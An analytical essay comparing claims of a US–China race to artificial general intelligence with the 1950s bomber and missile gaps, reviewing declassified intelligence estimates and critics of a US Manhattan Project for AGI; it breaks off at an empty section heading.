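# Is the US–China AGI race a new missile gap? The Cold War comparison and the evidence

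## The bomber gap and the missile gap: what was claimed and what was true

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, although definitions vary. The AGI race claim is that the United States and China are competing to build AGI first, and that the winner will gain a lasting advantage. Some critics compare this claim with two beliefs that American officials and politicians held in the 1950s: that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead of the United States in long-range bombers, and later in long-range missiles. Historians call these beliefs the bomber gap and the missile gap. Both were false, but the people who held them were mostly sensible and some of their evidence was good, so how they went wrong matters for the comparison.

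### The bomber gap

In the spring of 1954, American air attachés in Moscow watched a rehearsal for the May Day air show and reported seeing at least twelve, perhaps twenty, of a new jet bomber that appeared able to reach the United States. The Americans called it the Bison. US Air Force intelligence analysts reasoned that if the Soviet Union could fly that many, it had probably built 25 to 40. At the Soviet Aviation Day display on 13 July 1955, the attachés counted a formation of ten Bisons followed by two of nine. Air Force intelligence assumed that the real fleet was about twice the number that had flown past, and its forecasts for later years climbed steeply.

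Popular histories often add that the Soviets sent the same aircraft round twice. They may have, but the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that although some intelligence analysts came to suspect the trick years afterwards, nobody has confirmed it. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by the retired CIA analysts Bird and Bird, reprints his chapter alongside a formerly secret CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter.

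The analysts' production estimates mattered more than the display. One plant, at Fili in Moscow, built all the Bisons. Analysts worked out its floor space from German reconnaissance photographs captured in the war, assumed that the Soviets used the space efficiently and ran two shifts, and applied the "learning curve" by which American aircraft makers expected output to rise with practice. They also assumed that the Soviets would build a second plant once the first had reached peak production. These assumptions produced a forecast of about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had meanwhile concluded that the Soviets would need roughly 500 bombers to destroy their assumed targets, so each figure seemed to support the other.

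In 1956 the US intelligence agencies used this reasoning in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a formal joint judgement that also records any agency's dissent. They concluded that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to attack the United States. At one point the Air Force predicted 600 to 800 Bisons.

President Eisenhower doubted these claims but had no evidence against them, so he approved the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, to find out. One of its first flights seems to have made the overestimate worse. On 9 July 1956 the pilot Martin Knutson photographed about 30 Bisons on an airfield near Leningrad, and analysts multiplied that count by the number of Soviet bomber bases. The usual account, which draws on a later interview with Knutson, is that the photograph showed the whole Bison fleet.

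The first solid challenge to the bomber estimate came from the aircraft's tail numbers. The CIA had no charter for military analysis, but a group of its economists under Edward Proctor estimated Soviet military spending, and they knew how Soviet factories numbered their goods. In the attachés' long-range photographs they found Bisons with tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The Air Force had assumed batches of ten. If Fili was building in batches of five, output was about half the estimate, and the assumptions about shifts, the learning curve and the second plant no longer held. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh all the other evidence, which Kaplan says sounded entirely reasonable at the time.

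More U-2 flights slowly settled the matter. In April 1958 Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the NIEs, reported that the bomber programme seemed to be winding down. The Air Force responded that the missing production might be at Kuybyshev, Kazan or Irkutsk, which no U-2 had yet photographed. A flight over the Kuybyshev factory and a large bomber base in December 1959 found neither the aircraft nor the capacity to build them. In February 1960 the agencies expected the Soviets to have 135 heavy bombers of all types by the middle of the year, according to *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a declassified NIE published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. The Soviets built 93 Bisons in all, and the Bison lacked the range to attack much of the United States and return.

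### The missile gap

By then few people in Washington were worried about bombers. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. On 4 October a rocket of the same family put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit, and a second, much heavier satellite followed on 3 November.

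Historians still disagree about whether this surprised the American government. The National Security Archive's introduction to David (2020), in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target*, lists Sputnik and the first ICBM tests among the breakthroughs that American intelligence missed. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, argue that the government was not surprised, and that the press got the story wrong at first because it did not believe Eisenhower's calm explanations. Their view seems closer to the truth about the satellite. Moscow had announced its plans publicly, and a U-2 had photographed the new test range at Tyura Tam, in Kazakhstan, on 5 August, three weeks before the ICBM announcement. But for the first two firings, the agencies had only Soviet statements and the length of the test range to indicate how far or how accurately the missile could fly.

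A month after Sputnik, Eisenhower received a secret report from the Gaither Committee, a panel of outside experts he had appointed. It warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear strike force, on the ground. Word of the report leaked, and Democratic senators pressed for its release.

The first large missile numbers appeared in the same weeks. An NIE of 12 November 1957 estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash effort. In December the agencies issued a special estimate, NIE 11-10-57 (CIA, *The Soviet ICBM Program*, 1957). They expected a "first operational capability" of up to 10 prototype missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and thought the Soviets could probably have 100 missiles about a year after that and 500 within two or three years.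 These figures rested on four launches from Tyura Tam, two of which had carried satellites. The Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence dissented, arguing that the first two firings had been rehearsals for the satellites and that the ICBM test programme proper had not begun.

In August 1958 the agencies moved the dates back a little. In NIE 11-5-58, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, they put the first ten missiles in 1959, 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or at the latest 1962. In a footnote that got less attention than it deserved, they explained that they had picked 100 and 500 "arbitrarily" to give some measure of Soviet capacity, and did not mean them as an estimate of what the Soviets would need or stock. They also admitted that they had no direct evidence of Soviet preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs. Six months later, a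 paper by the CIA (1959) repeated that analysts had chosen 100 and 500 as yardsticks because they lacked evidence of Soviet intentions.

Kaplan thinks the figure of 500 ICBMs was left over from the earlier bomber estimate. In his account, when the 500 bombers failed to appear, Air Force intelligence "essentially changed" the word bombers to ICBMs and kept both the number and the belief that the Soviets were building a force to destroy SAC. That may be too neat, and the estimates themselves do not prove it, but they do support the weaker claim that nobody had derived the number from anything seen in the Soviet Union.

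Soviet statements took the place of the missing evidence. Moscow announced in December 1958 that its ICBMs were in mass production, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, repeated the claim to the world on 5 February 1959. He also bragged that missiles were coming off the line like sausages. In June 1959, CIA analysts assessing these statements accepted as fact that mass production had begun.

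By the summer of 1958 the Soviets had fired only six ICBMs, and then the firings stopped for a while. Colonel Thomas Lanphier told Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Secretary of the Air Force, that the true number was much higher and that the CIA was concealing it. Lanphier had friends in Air Force intelligence and worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM. In August Symington took him to see Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA. An interagency committee under an Air Force colonel investigated the charge and found no evidence for it. Its best guess was that Lanphier's sources had been counting tests of shorter-range missiles. Lanphier then argued that, in Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty test flights before it was fit for use, so if the Soviets had fired only six, they could not be on course for the forecast 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960. He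 concluded that the test count was wrong, but his argument should also have raised doubts about the forecast.

The forecast was wrong, and over the next year the agencies began to say so. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviets to make another 20 to 30 test flights by July 1959. When it met again that August, it learned of only 15 flights and concluded that the pace was "deliberate". NIE 11-8-59, issued in February 1960, followed the panel's view. It found no crash programme and projected 35 missiles on launchers in mid-1960 and 140 to 200 a year later. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and projected 640 for mid-1963 and 880 for mid-1964, because he believed Soviet leaders wanted decisive military superiority and would not settle for deterrence.

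The lower estimates did little to help the administration in public. In January 1960 the Defense Secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, and explained that the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do, rather than what they could do. To the administration's opponents, this sounded as if the method had been changed to get a better result. Senator Lyndon Johnson told Dulles at a closed hearing that he meant to find out why "the yardstick" had changed. Newspapers were printing far larger figures. In October 1959 the widely read columnist Joseph Alsop had written of 1,500 Soviet missiles by 1963 against 130 American ones. John F. Kennedy, who had been using the phrase "missile gap" since August 1958, made American weakness a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

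The government kept searching for operational Soviet missile sites and finding none. Early in 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations, many of them from a list that the Air Force had been reluctant to share. It confirmed one, the test range, and classed four more as possible. On 1 May the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph some of the likeliest places, and the flights over Soviet territory ended. That August's estimate, NIE 11-8-60, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (published by the Office of the Historian), records the agencies' agreement that they could not positively identify a single operational launching site. It then gives three rival forecasts for mid-1963: 400 launchers (Dulles), 700 (the Air Force) and 200 (the Army and the Navy).

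Corona was a secret American satellite that photographed the ground and dropped its film back to earth. It first succeeded in August 1960, after more than a dozen failures, and that one mission returned more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, and the first batch held no direct evidence on ICBM deployment. The second successful mission, in December, covered one ICBM site.

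In February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's new Defense Secretary, told reporters that there was no missile gap, or that if there was one it favoured the United States. He had looked at the Corona photographs himself and seen no launchers. In the spring Colonel Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and the Soviet ICBM force practically nonexistent. The NIE of June 1961 still gave the Soviets 50 to 100 launchers, though it acknowledged that the lack of confirming evidence could mean either that coverage was poor or that there was little to find. The agencies issued the estimate that ended the dispute, NIE 11-8/1-61, on 21 September 1961, only after satellites had photographed two ICBM complexes in June and July.

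### How many missiles there were

The table compares forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers with the totals American analysts reached in the 1960s, when they reviewed the whole Soviet programme. The figures for February 1960 and June 1961, and the later totals, are in the Parkinson and Potter history that Bird and Bird reprint.

| Date | Agencies, Feb 1960 | Air Force dissent, Feb 1960 | Agencies, June 1961 | Agencies, Sept 1961 | Launchers, by later analysis |
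|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

Books and articles variously credit the Soviet Union with 4, 10 or 25 ICBMs in 1961. All three numbers come from credible sources, but they measure different things. The 4 is later analysts' total of launchers for the middle of the year. The 10 and the 25 are the ends of the September range in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). At the low end, the agencies allowed for the Soviets being able to fire only a token salvo, from the test range and perhaps one operational complex at Plesetsk. At the high end, they allowed for a few more complexes that nobody had found. The agencies had identified sites,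 five of them confirmed or possible, and inferred the number of launchers, though later writers sometimes present the 10 as a count of missiles in a photograph.

The agencies also distinguished missiles from launchers. They thought each launcher could probably fire again after some hours, so the Soviets may have had more missiles than they could fire at once. In February 1960, the drafters expected the Soviets to have 175 to 270 missiles in mid-1961, but only 140 to 200 on launchers. The early forecasts of 100 and 500 counted missiles held by trained units at finished sites, and the drafters only later made launchers their main measure.

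The usual figures for American missiles in 1961 are about 40 and 57. The United States was adding missiles throughout the year, so the date of the count probably explains much of the difference. Both figures are well above 25. The Air Force was the only agency that still held that the Soviets had had about 50 launchers in mid-1961.

The September estimate correctly forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963; a later total was 91. In October 1963, in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies put the operational force at 105 to 120. Once they had photographs of sites under construction, they could forecast rather well at least two years out, though later in the decade they underestimated Soviet forces by about as much as they had once overestimated them, according to the CIA's *Part II Soviet Strategic Force Development from Intentions and Capabilities*. The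 September estimate also showed that the Soviet Union had built missiles on a large scale. Khrushchev's boasts were false about the missiles that could hit the United States, but he had some 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe.

### Why the estimates were wrong

Most of the error came from estimating what the Soviets could build instead of what they had built. The claim that the USSR could have 500 ICBMs by 1961 was about the capacity of factories and training schools, and it may have been true. Even the February 1960 estimate, which began to consider Soviet intentions, based the low end of its range on the output of one missile plant and the high end on the output of two. Calculations of capacity could not show how many missiles Soviet leaders had decided to deploy. In 1961, the agencies concluded that those leaders had chosen in about 1958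 to deploy only a few of their first ICBM and press on with a smaller successor.

The Soviets had good reason to deploy few of their first intercontinental missile, which the Americans called the SS-6. It worked well as a space rocket, but it was a poor weapon because it was enormous, needed elaborate launch facilities, and used supercooled fuel that could not stay in the tanks for long. American analysts knew some of this, but they also knew that the Soviets were still testing the SS-6. Parkinson and Potter judge those tests to have been the strongest evidence available, though they were misleading.

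Gaps in the U-2 photographs made the mistake hard to correct. Showing that the Soviets had no large missile force required looking everywhere it might be, and the U-2 never came close to doing that, so the Air Force could always answer that the missiles were somewhere else. Some of its generals, on SAC's intelligence staff, gave briefings about ICBMs hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The Army's intelligence chief disagreed in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate. He argued that much of the direct evidence was negative and that his colleagues overestimated the missile force because they dismissed this evidence as insufficient.

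He had the stronger argument, even on the evidence available at the time. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, had asked American contractors what it takes to deploy ICBMs. He had calculated that a force of 500 would need many factories and up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide. Still, the Air Force's worry had some basis. Of the five sites that the agencies listed in September 1961, two were in places nobody had suspected before the satellites passed over, and the agencies estimated that they had good coverage of only slightly more than half of the most likely areas.

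Each of the armed services also had money at stake. A big Soviet missile force justified a big American one, which the Air Force would own, while a small Soviet force left more of the budget for the Army and the Navy. The services' forecasts matched their interests. For mid-1961, the Air Force had forecast 200 launchers, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Army and Navy came closest, though even 50 was more than ten times too many. Few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took their forecast seriously, because the two services had an obvious reason to want a low number. The Navy also had a credibility problem because the head of its intelligence office had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb.

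Khrushchev's bluff worked largely because earlier Soviet boasts had been fairly reliable. When Moscow announced its first ICBM test in 1957, American analysts reasoned in their December estimate that past Soviet statements of this kind had generally rested on real performance or assured capability, and in that case they were correct. The earlier true claims made the later ones about mass production more believable, and Western agencies had no spy with access to the missile programme who could contradict them.

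Secrecy, some of it American, also helped sustain the belief in a missile gap. Eisenhower would not tell Congress about the U-2, so Symington and his colleagues heard officials deny the gap without being told why. From 1959 the RAND Corporation, the research institute whose studies shaped much of the nuclear debate, received its intelligence only from the Air Force, because the CIA had stopped sending National Intelligence Estimates to contractors. RAND's analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack with only 150 missiles, because they did not know that other agencies were predicting 50.

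### What Eisenhower and Kennedy knew

The documents do not support the claim, made in some popular accounts, that Eisenhower's government knew from the U-2 photographs that the estimates were false. Dulles gave senators the forecast of 140 to 200 launchers behind closed doors, where he was not campaigning, and his own analysts believed it. Bird and Bird, who had good reason to praise the U-2, concede that its photographs never answered the crucial question of how many ICBMs the Soviets had deployed.

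Eisenhower had good reason to be suspicious of the missile gap forecasts. In 1958 he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster read the old NIEs and reported that the second Bison plant had never been built. After that Eisenhower felt safe in resisting alarm about a new gap, and he was right to. But he was judging the forecasters, and he knew little more than they did about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. This was partly his own choice, because he was worried by Soviet protests and stopped the U-2 flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy.

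It is harder to tell whether Kennedy believed his own claims about the gap. Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, says outright that he lied. By this account, CIA briefers told Kennedy during the campaign that there was no gap, and Eisenhower told him so again the day before the inauguration. Yet on 8 February 1961, when reporters asked about McNamara's remark, Kennedy said it would be premature to judge whether there was a gap. McNamara later gave a kinder explanation, that Symington had passed Kennedy the inflated Air Force figures and Kennedy had believed them.

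"The missile gap" could mean that the Soviets could disarm or outmatch the United States, or only that they had more ICBMs or soon would. McNamara could rule out the first at once. By Reeves's account, he told Kennedy that the country could absorb a full Soviet missile attack and still destroy 100 Soviet cities, a claim that counted all US weapons. The second was still an open question. Kennedy surely knew by February that the men best placed to judge did not believe in the gap, and his answer spared him embarrassment, but it was also a fair description of the written evidence. The CIA's standing estimate for that summer was still 150 Soviet launchers, and the agencies did not cut the figure below 50 until September.

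## The critics' case: the AGI race claim repeats the missile gap

People who doubt that the United States should race China to AGI have invoked the missile gap for several years. They agree that Washington should not sprint, but they disagree on more than the shared slogan suggests, including whether China is far behind.

### Warnings of an "AI gap"

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2022, made an early version of the comparison. It covered supposed races in space weapons, cyber weapons, hypersonic missiles and AI, and warned of mistaken sprints, in which a country hurries to build a weapon because it wrongly thinks a rival is about to build it first. It used a test from the political scientist Charles Glaser, who calls arming "suboptimal" when a state's decision to build up poorly matches the dangers it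 faces.

Their main example was the missile gap. Experts who believed in it pushed for a crash American ICBM programme to stop the Soviets from exploiting a lead they did not have. The writers argue that the programme was unnecessary for that purpose and hastened the present situation, in which a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. Their second example is the wartime fear of a Nazi atomic bomb, but they accept that the scientists who pressed for an American bomb in 1942 were right to do so given what they knew then. This is a large concession, because it means a crash programme can be reasonable even when it is mistaken. The remedy is then better intelligence about the rival, which the writers ask for. The missile gap alone does not show that China is not a serious competitor.

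They cite Missy Cummings, an AI expert, who argues that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily, and that other countries may then spend heavily trying to match abilities that nobody has. Khrushchev's boast that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles like sausages was a similar bluff. They also dismiss the "frothier warnings" of an AI gap then circulating in Washington, because the United States and its allies dominated the semiconductor supply chain, high-impact research and talent. They note that more than 85 percent of Chinese PhD students in the United States stayed after graduating.

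The writers quote the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, for the claim that the 1961 National Intelligence Estimate found exactly four Soviet ICBMs, but that figure comes from later analysis. In September 1961, the intelligence agencies' own range went as high as 25 launchers. The supposed missile gap had disappeared by then, but the agencies were still unsure how many launchers the Soviets had.

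The article's discussion of AI is also dated. It came out four months before ChatGPT and covered AI rivalry in general, without discussing AGI. Some of its evidence of American strength would be harder to use now. In 2026 Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent 35 years building American companies' businesses in China, wrote that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers and that about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. The number of papers doesn't show how influential they are, and many Chinese-born researchers work in America. Still, a critic today would have to argue for American strength in research and talent, which the Bulletin article could more or less assert.

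The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has likened Chinese experts' discussions of American military AI to American worries about the missile gap. It found that these experts tend to overestimate American capabilities, sometimes because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections. They fear, for instance, that American AI could overwhelm Chinese air defences or leave Beijing less time to respond to an attack. CSET could compare these fears only with open sources, so some apparent exaggerations might be fair guesses about secret programmes. But if the finding is right, both countries can overestimate each other at the same time.

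### The Commission and its Manhattan Project

The journalist Garrison Lovely applied the comparison specifically to AGI in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The article's main example was the *2024 Annual Report to Congress* from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), published the same day, 19 November 2024. The commission's advice does not bind Congress, but lawmakers use its annual report as a guide to China policy.

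The report contained 32 recommendations, six of them on emerging technology, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The commissioners' top recommendation was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

Lovely searched the report for evidence behind Helberg's statement and found none. AGI comes up only a handful of times in its 793 pages, always in passages recommending that the United States build it. Lovely found little on China's plans for AI beyond summaries of its wish for an industry that could withstand American containment. Helberg did not reply to a request for comment.

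Other passages from the report fit this reading. The technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), opens with the claim that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour, and that Xi Jinping's China has seen the advantage of seizing the "high ground" in innovation. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commissioners' judgement that the two countries are "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. These claims are about technology in general, and a government can want to lead in batteries, chips and machine learning without planning to build AGI.

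The commissioners had also had a chance to gather more specific evidence at a February 2024 hearing, where Helberg gave an opening statement (USCC, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, 2024). If they had good evidence by November that Beijing was trying to reach AGI first, their request for a new Manhattan Project was the natural place to present it.

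So Lovely's central complaint is strong. The Commission proposed a programme on a wartime model, and one of its members justified it by citing a rival's intentions, which the report did not document. On this point the Commission had less evidence than the Air Force did in 1958. The Air Force could point to missile tests, and soon afterwards to a Soviet leader who claimed to be mass-producing the missiles. Lovely observes that, of the two superpowers, only the US had a government commission publicly demanding a militarised race to superintelligence.

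But this does not show that China was not racing, as Lovely acknowledges. As with the Soviet launch sites, finding nothing means little until someone has looked in most of the likely places. The commission, which devoted almost none of its report to the question, had not done that. Its lack of evidence is a reason to distrust Helberg's confidence, but only a very weak reason to believe that China was not racing.

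Lovely offers some evidence about China, including a 2017 state plan whose economic targets look like ordinary industrial ambition, and signs that Chinese leaders had begun to worry about AI safety. The most striking testimony is in a comment by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, which Lovely appended to the article. Gwern relays what the podcaster Steve Hsu, for years a China hawk, reported after meeting investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. By this account, there was no Chinese Manhattan Project. Nobody wanted to spend a billion dollars on a single training run without clear backing from the top leaders, who were more concerned about chips, Taiwan and demographics. If the Americans achieved something important, China could copy it a few years later and profit from it.

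That evidence is second-hand, and it describes the mood of late 2024, before the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek became famous in January 2025. It also supports the critics only in part, because a country that plans to follow fast is not racing to be first but still intends to catch up. Such a country might quickly abandon its relaxed attitude if the leader seemed about to move too far ahead to catch.

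Lovely also found technical errors in the report. The commissioners referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. They confused ChatGPT, the chat service, with the models behind it, described OpenAI as "a closed model" when it is a company, and wrote that generative models can "transmit algorithms into text". These errors are embarrassing in a proposal for a national AGI programme, but they are little help in judging what China is doing. The Air Force analysts of the 1950s understood aircraft production very well and still forecast hundreds of bombers that the Soviets never built.

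The definition of AGI is a more serious problem. The commissioners defined it as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, then added that such systems would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". (MeriTalk quotes the word as "usurp", which is either a copying error or wording the Commission later corrected.) Matching people in general and beating the best person alive at everything are very different goals. A programme that adopted both would have no clear end point, and an analyst could not say whether China was racing towards the same thing. The agencies that argued in 1960 about how many ICBMs the Soviets had did not face this difficulty, because they knew what an ICBM was.

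In February 2025, Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) reported that the Commission still wanted a Manhattan-like project, and described a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China. A year later, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by one of its research groups, described a different danger. China's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, need less computing power to put to use. Chinese manufacturers can therefore spread them through their factories and collect industrial data that nobody else has, even if American controls keep the best chips out of China. This is a reason to worry about Chinese competition, but it bears little resemblance to Helberg's description of China and is close to what some critics of the race say China is really doing.

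Lovely ends by comparing the AGI race claim to the missile gap, saying that hawks made "evidence-free" claims while contrary intelligence was buried or ignored, and that those claims helped elect Kennedy and justify a huge build-up. This account is too simple, because believers in the missile gap had real evidence but reasoned badly from it, and there was no decisive contrary intelligence to bury until 1961. The accurate history makes a better parallel. Much of Washington treated the agencies' arbitrary yardsticks of 100 and 500 missiles as a forecast of what the Soviets would do. Helberg took a similar step in going from China's general ambition in AI to a Chinese race for AGI.

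By 2026 the comparison had become fairly common. *Do We Have an AI Gap*, for example, used it to answer Senator Dave McCormick's worries about Chinese dominance in AI. On 6 October 2026 the national security site Just Security put it in a headline. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) responds to the argument that China will "win the AI race" if the United States paces its own AI development, and holds that this misreads Beijing's capabilities. Lovely had objected in 2024 to people who used China as a reason to start a giant programme, whereas Vagle objects to people who use it as a reason not to slow down.

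### What the argument assumes

No single critic makes the whole argument, but it is possible to put one together from their various claims:

1. On the history: Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles. They were wrong, and acting on the belief was costly and dangerous.
2. On capability: China is less able to reach AGI first than the race claim implies.
3. On intent: China's leaders are not trying to reach AGI first, or at least nobody has produced good evidence that they are.
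4. On motive: many of the people who promote the race claim gain from it, which helps explain how it spreads without good evidence.
5. Therefore the United States should not treat AGI as a race that it has to win.

The Bulletin's writers relied mostly on capability, and blamed the error more on cognitive and cultural biases than on anyone's interests. Lovely relied mostly on intent, while Vagle's argument is about capability. These claims need separate evidence, because one can be true while another is false. China might be well behind and trying desperately to catch up, or nearly level and uninterested in AGI.

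The critics' claim about motive is the easiest to make, but it is their weakest evidence. Lovely noticed that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's new chief lobbyist, had warned a Washington think tank of a "compute gap", and Helberg was an adviser to the head of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon. These interests shouldn't be ignored, but little can be concluded from them. The Army and Navy also had an interest in their low missile estimate, which was the closest to the truth. And some of the people who shaped American policy on Chinese AI weren't selling anything. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, despite its title, traces the 2022 chip controls partly to officials such as Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched threats to human survival at Oxford.

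The claim about intent has the closest Cold War parallel, because believers in the missile gap confused what the Soviets could build with what they had decided to build. Someone who infers that China must be racing to AGI because it has the engineers, the money and the ambition is making the same error. The conclusion could still be true, just as the missile gap prediction would have been right if the Soviet Union had decided to build 500 of its first ICBMs.

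The comparison is looser on capability than its users tend to admit. Believers in the missile gap thought that the Soviets were ahead or soon would be. The commissioners called the two countries neck and neck, and people can fear that China will overtake a slower America without thinking that China leads today. To show that such people are repeating the missile gap, a critic has to show that the American lead is at least large enough to survive whatever slowdown is under discussion, which is harder than showing that China is not ahead.

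### Critics who think China is close

Not every opponent of the race would try to establish it. Graylin says in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (Asia Society Center for China Analysis, 2026) that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls on chips. He also points out that in April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. That partly reflects their low prices, so it is better evidence of popularity than of ability.

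Graylin instead disputes the race claim's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. He thinks the race has no finish line. AI improves continuously, competitors copy each advance, and the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. A writer in Lawfare goes a little further, arguing that because knowledge leaks, a leader who speeds up may also speed up its rivals and so fail to widen its lead.

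Graylin's best example is military. The Pentagon can take more than 12 months to certify an AI model for its most sensitive work. If the lead over China is two or three months, China will have caught up with a new American model long before American forces can use it. The only way to exploit the lead would be an all-out surprise attack with an untested system, and even a successful attack would bring devastating retaliation. The argument is persuasive about weapons that have to go through procurement, but less so about the possibility that worries many believers in the race, that AI will speed up AI research and turn a lead of months into a much longer one.

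Gwern reached the same doubt from the opposite assumption. In the comment that Lovely reprinted, Gwern supposed that the United States would beat China easily, since only one side was racing, and asked what it would do next. Xi would realise his mistake and order a crash programme, and America might have a lead of a year or two. It could hack Chinese laboratories, threaten air strikes, license the technology to Beijing, or enjoy the economic growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern argued that nobody calling for a race had said which of these they were prepared to do. That is a good question to put to the Commission, however far behind China is.

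Graylin also thinks Washington is wrong to act as if it were in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does better by competing whatever the other does. He thinks the Stag Hunt is a better model. In that game, two hunters who work together can catch a stag that feeds them both for a month. Either can instead catch a hare alone and eat for a week, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Going for the stag is the better bet only if the other hunter has more than about a one in four chance of joining in. In Graylin's view, the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself, while China is catching hares by using AI in its factories and hospitals. He wants both countries to concentrate on practical uses like these for now and pursue superintelligence together later.

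In the Stag Hunt, the lone hunter fails because catching a stag takes two people, but Graylin gives no reason to think that building superintelligence takes two countries. If one country can do it, the Stag Hunt does not show that America will fail by acting alone. He grants that on national security the rivalry is closer to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side can reward or punish the other's last move. That comparison seems more accurate, but cooperation then depends on each government being able to see what the other is doing.

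His case against chip controls has a similar weakness. Graylin says that denying chips to China does not preserve the American lead and speeds up the development of Chinese alternatives. He also says that Beijing is slowing its own laboratories by restricting their purchases of Nvidia's chips. If so, a shortage caused by Washington should slow them too. He concedes that the controls have held back Chinese chipmakers in the near term and might buy time in a war, so the disagreement is about whether the delay is worth speeding up the development of Chinese alternatives.

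Graylin partly agrees with Lovely. He describes Chinese AI as many companies competing for customers, though he accepts that the state can direct them when it thinks vital interests are at stake. He thinks China is aiming mainly for wide practical use of AI. He says the loudest believers in a decisive advantage are AI laboratories and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more public money.

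However, Graylin's and Vagle's views of China's capability cannot both support the same comparison. If Americans have exaggerated what China can do, the missile gap is a fair parallel. If China is two or three months behind, people who say it is close are right, and Graylin's objection is that a slight lead is not worth much. That objection is closer to McNamara's assurance to Kennedy that the United States could still retaliate after a full Soviet attack, which would have been comforting even if the Soviets had had many missiles.

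The two positions also lead to different policies. A critic who thinks China is far behind because it lacks chips has a reason to keep the chip controls, since they would help make it safe for America to slow down. Graylin, who claims that controls cannot preserve a lead, wants to narrow them. Evidence of a wide gap would support the first critic and weaken Graylin's claim, while evidence of a narrow gap would do the reverse.

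A critic could combine both arguments by saying that if China is far behind, there is no need to race, and if it is close, there is no lasting lead to win. This is a reasonable way to argue under uncertainty, but it omits the case that most alarms believers in the race, in which China is close and a lead of a few months at the right moment is enough.

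## The charge of mirror-imaging: reading American aims into China

Some critics of the AGI race claim say it arose because Americans who believe that the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest assumed that China's leaders believe this too. Intelligence analysts call this mistake mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary reasons the way you do and wants the same things. The standard book on such mistakes, Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), grew out of articles written for CIA analysts. *Cognitive traps for intelligence analysis*, an encyclopaedia article that draws on the book, calls mirror-imaging the most common of the traps that come from an analyst's own personality.

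### An example from the 1960s

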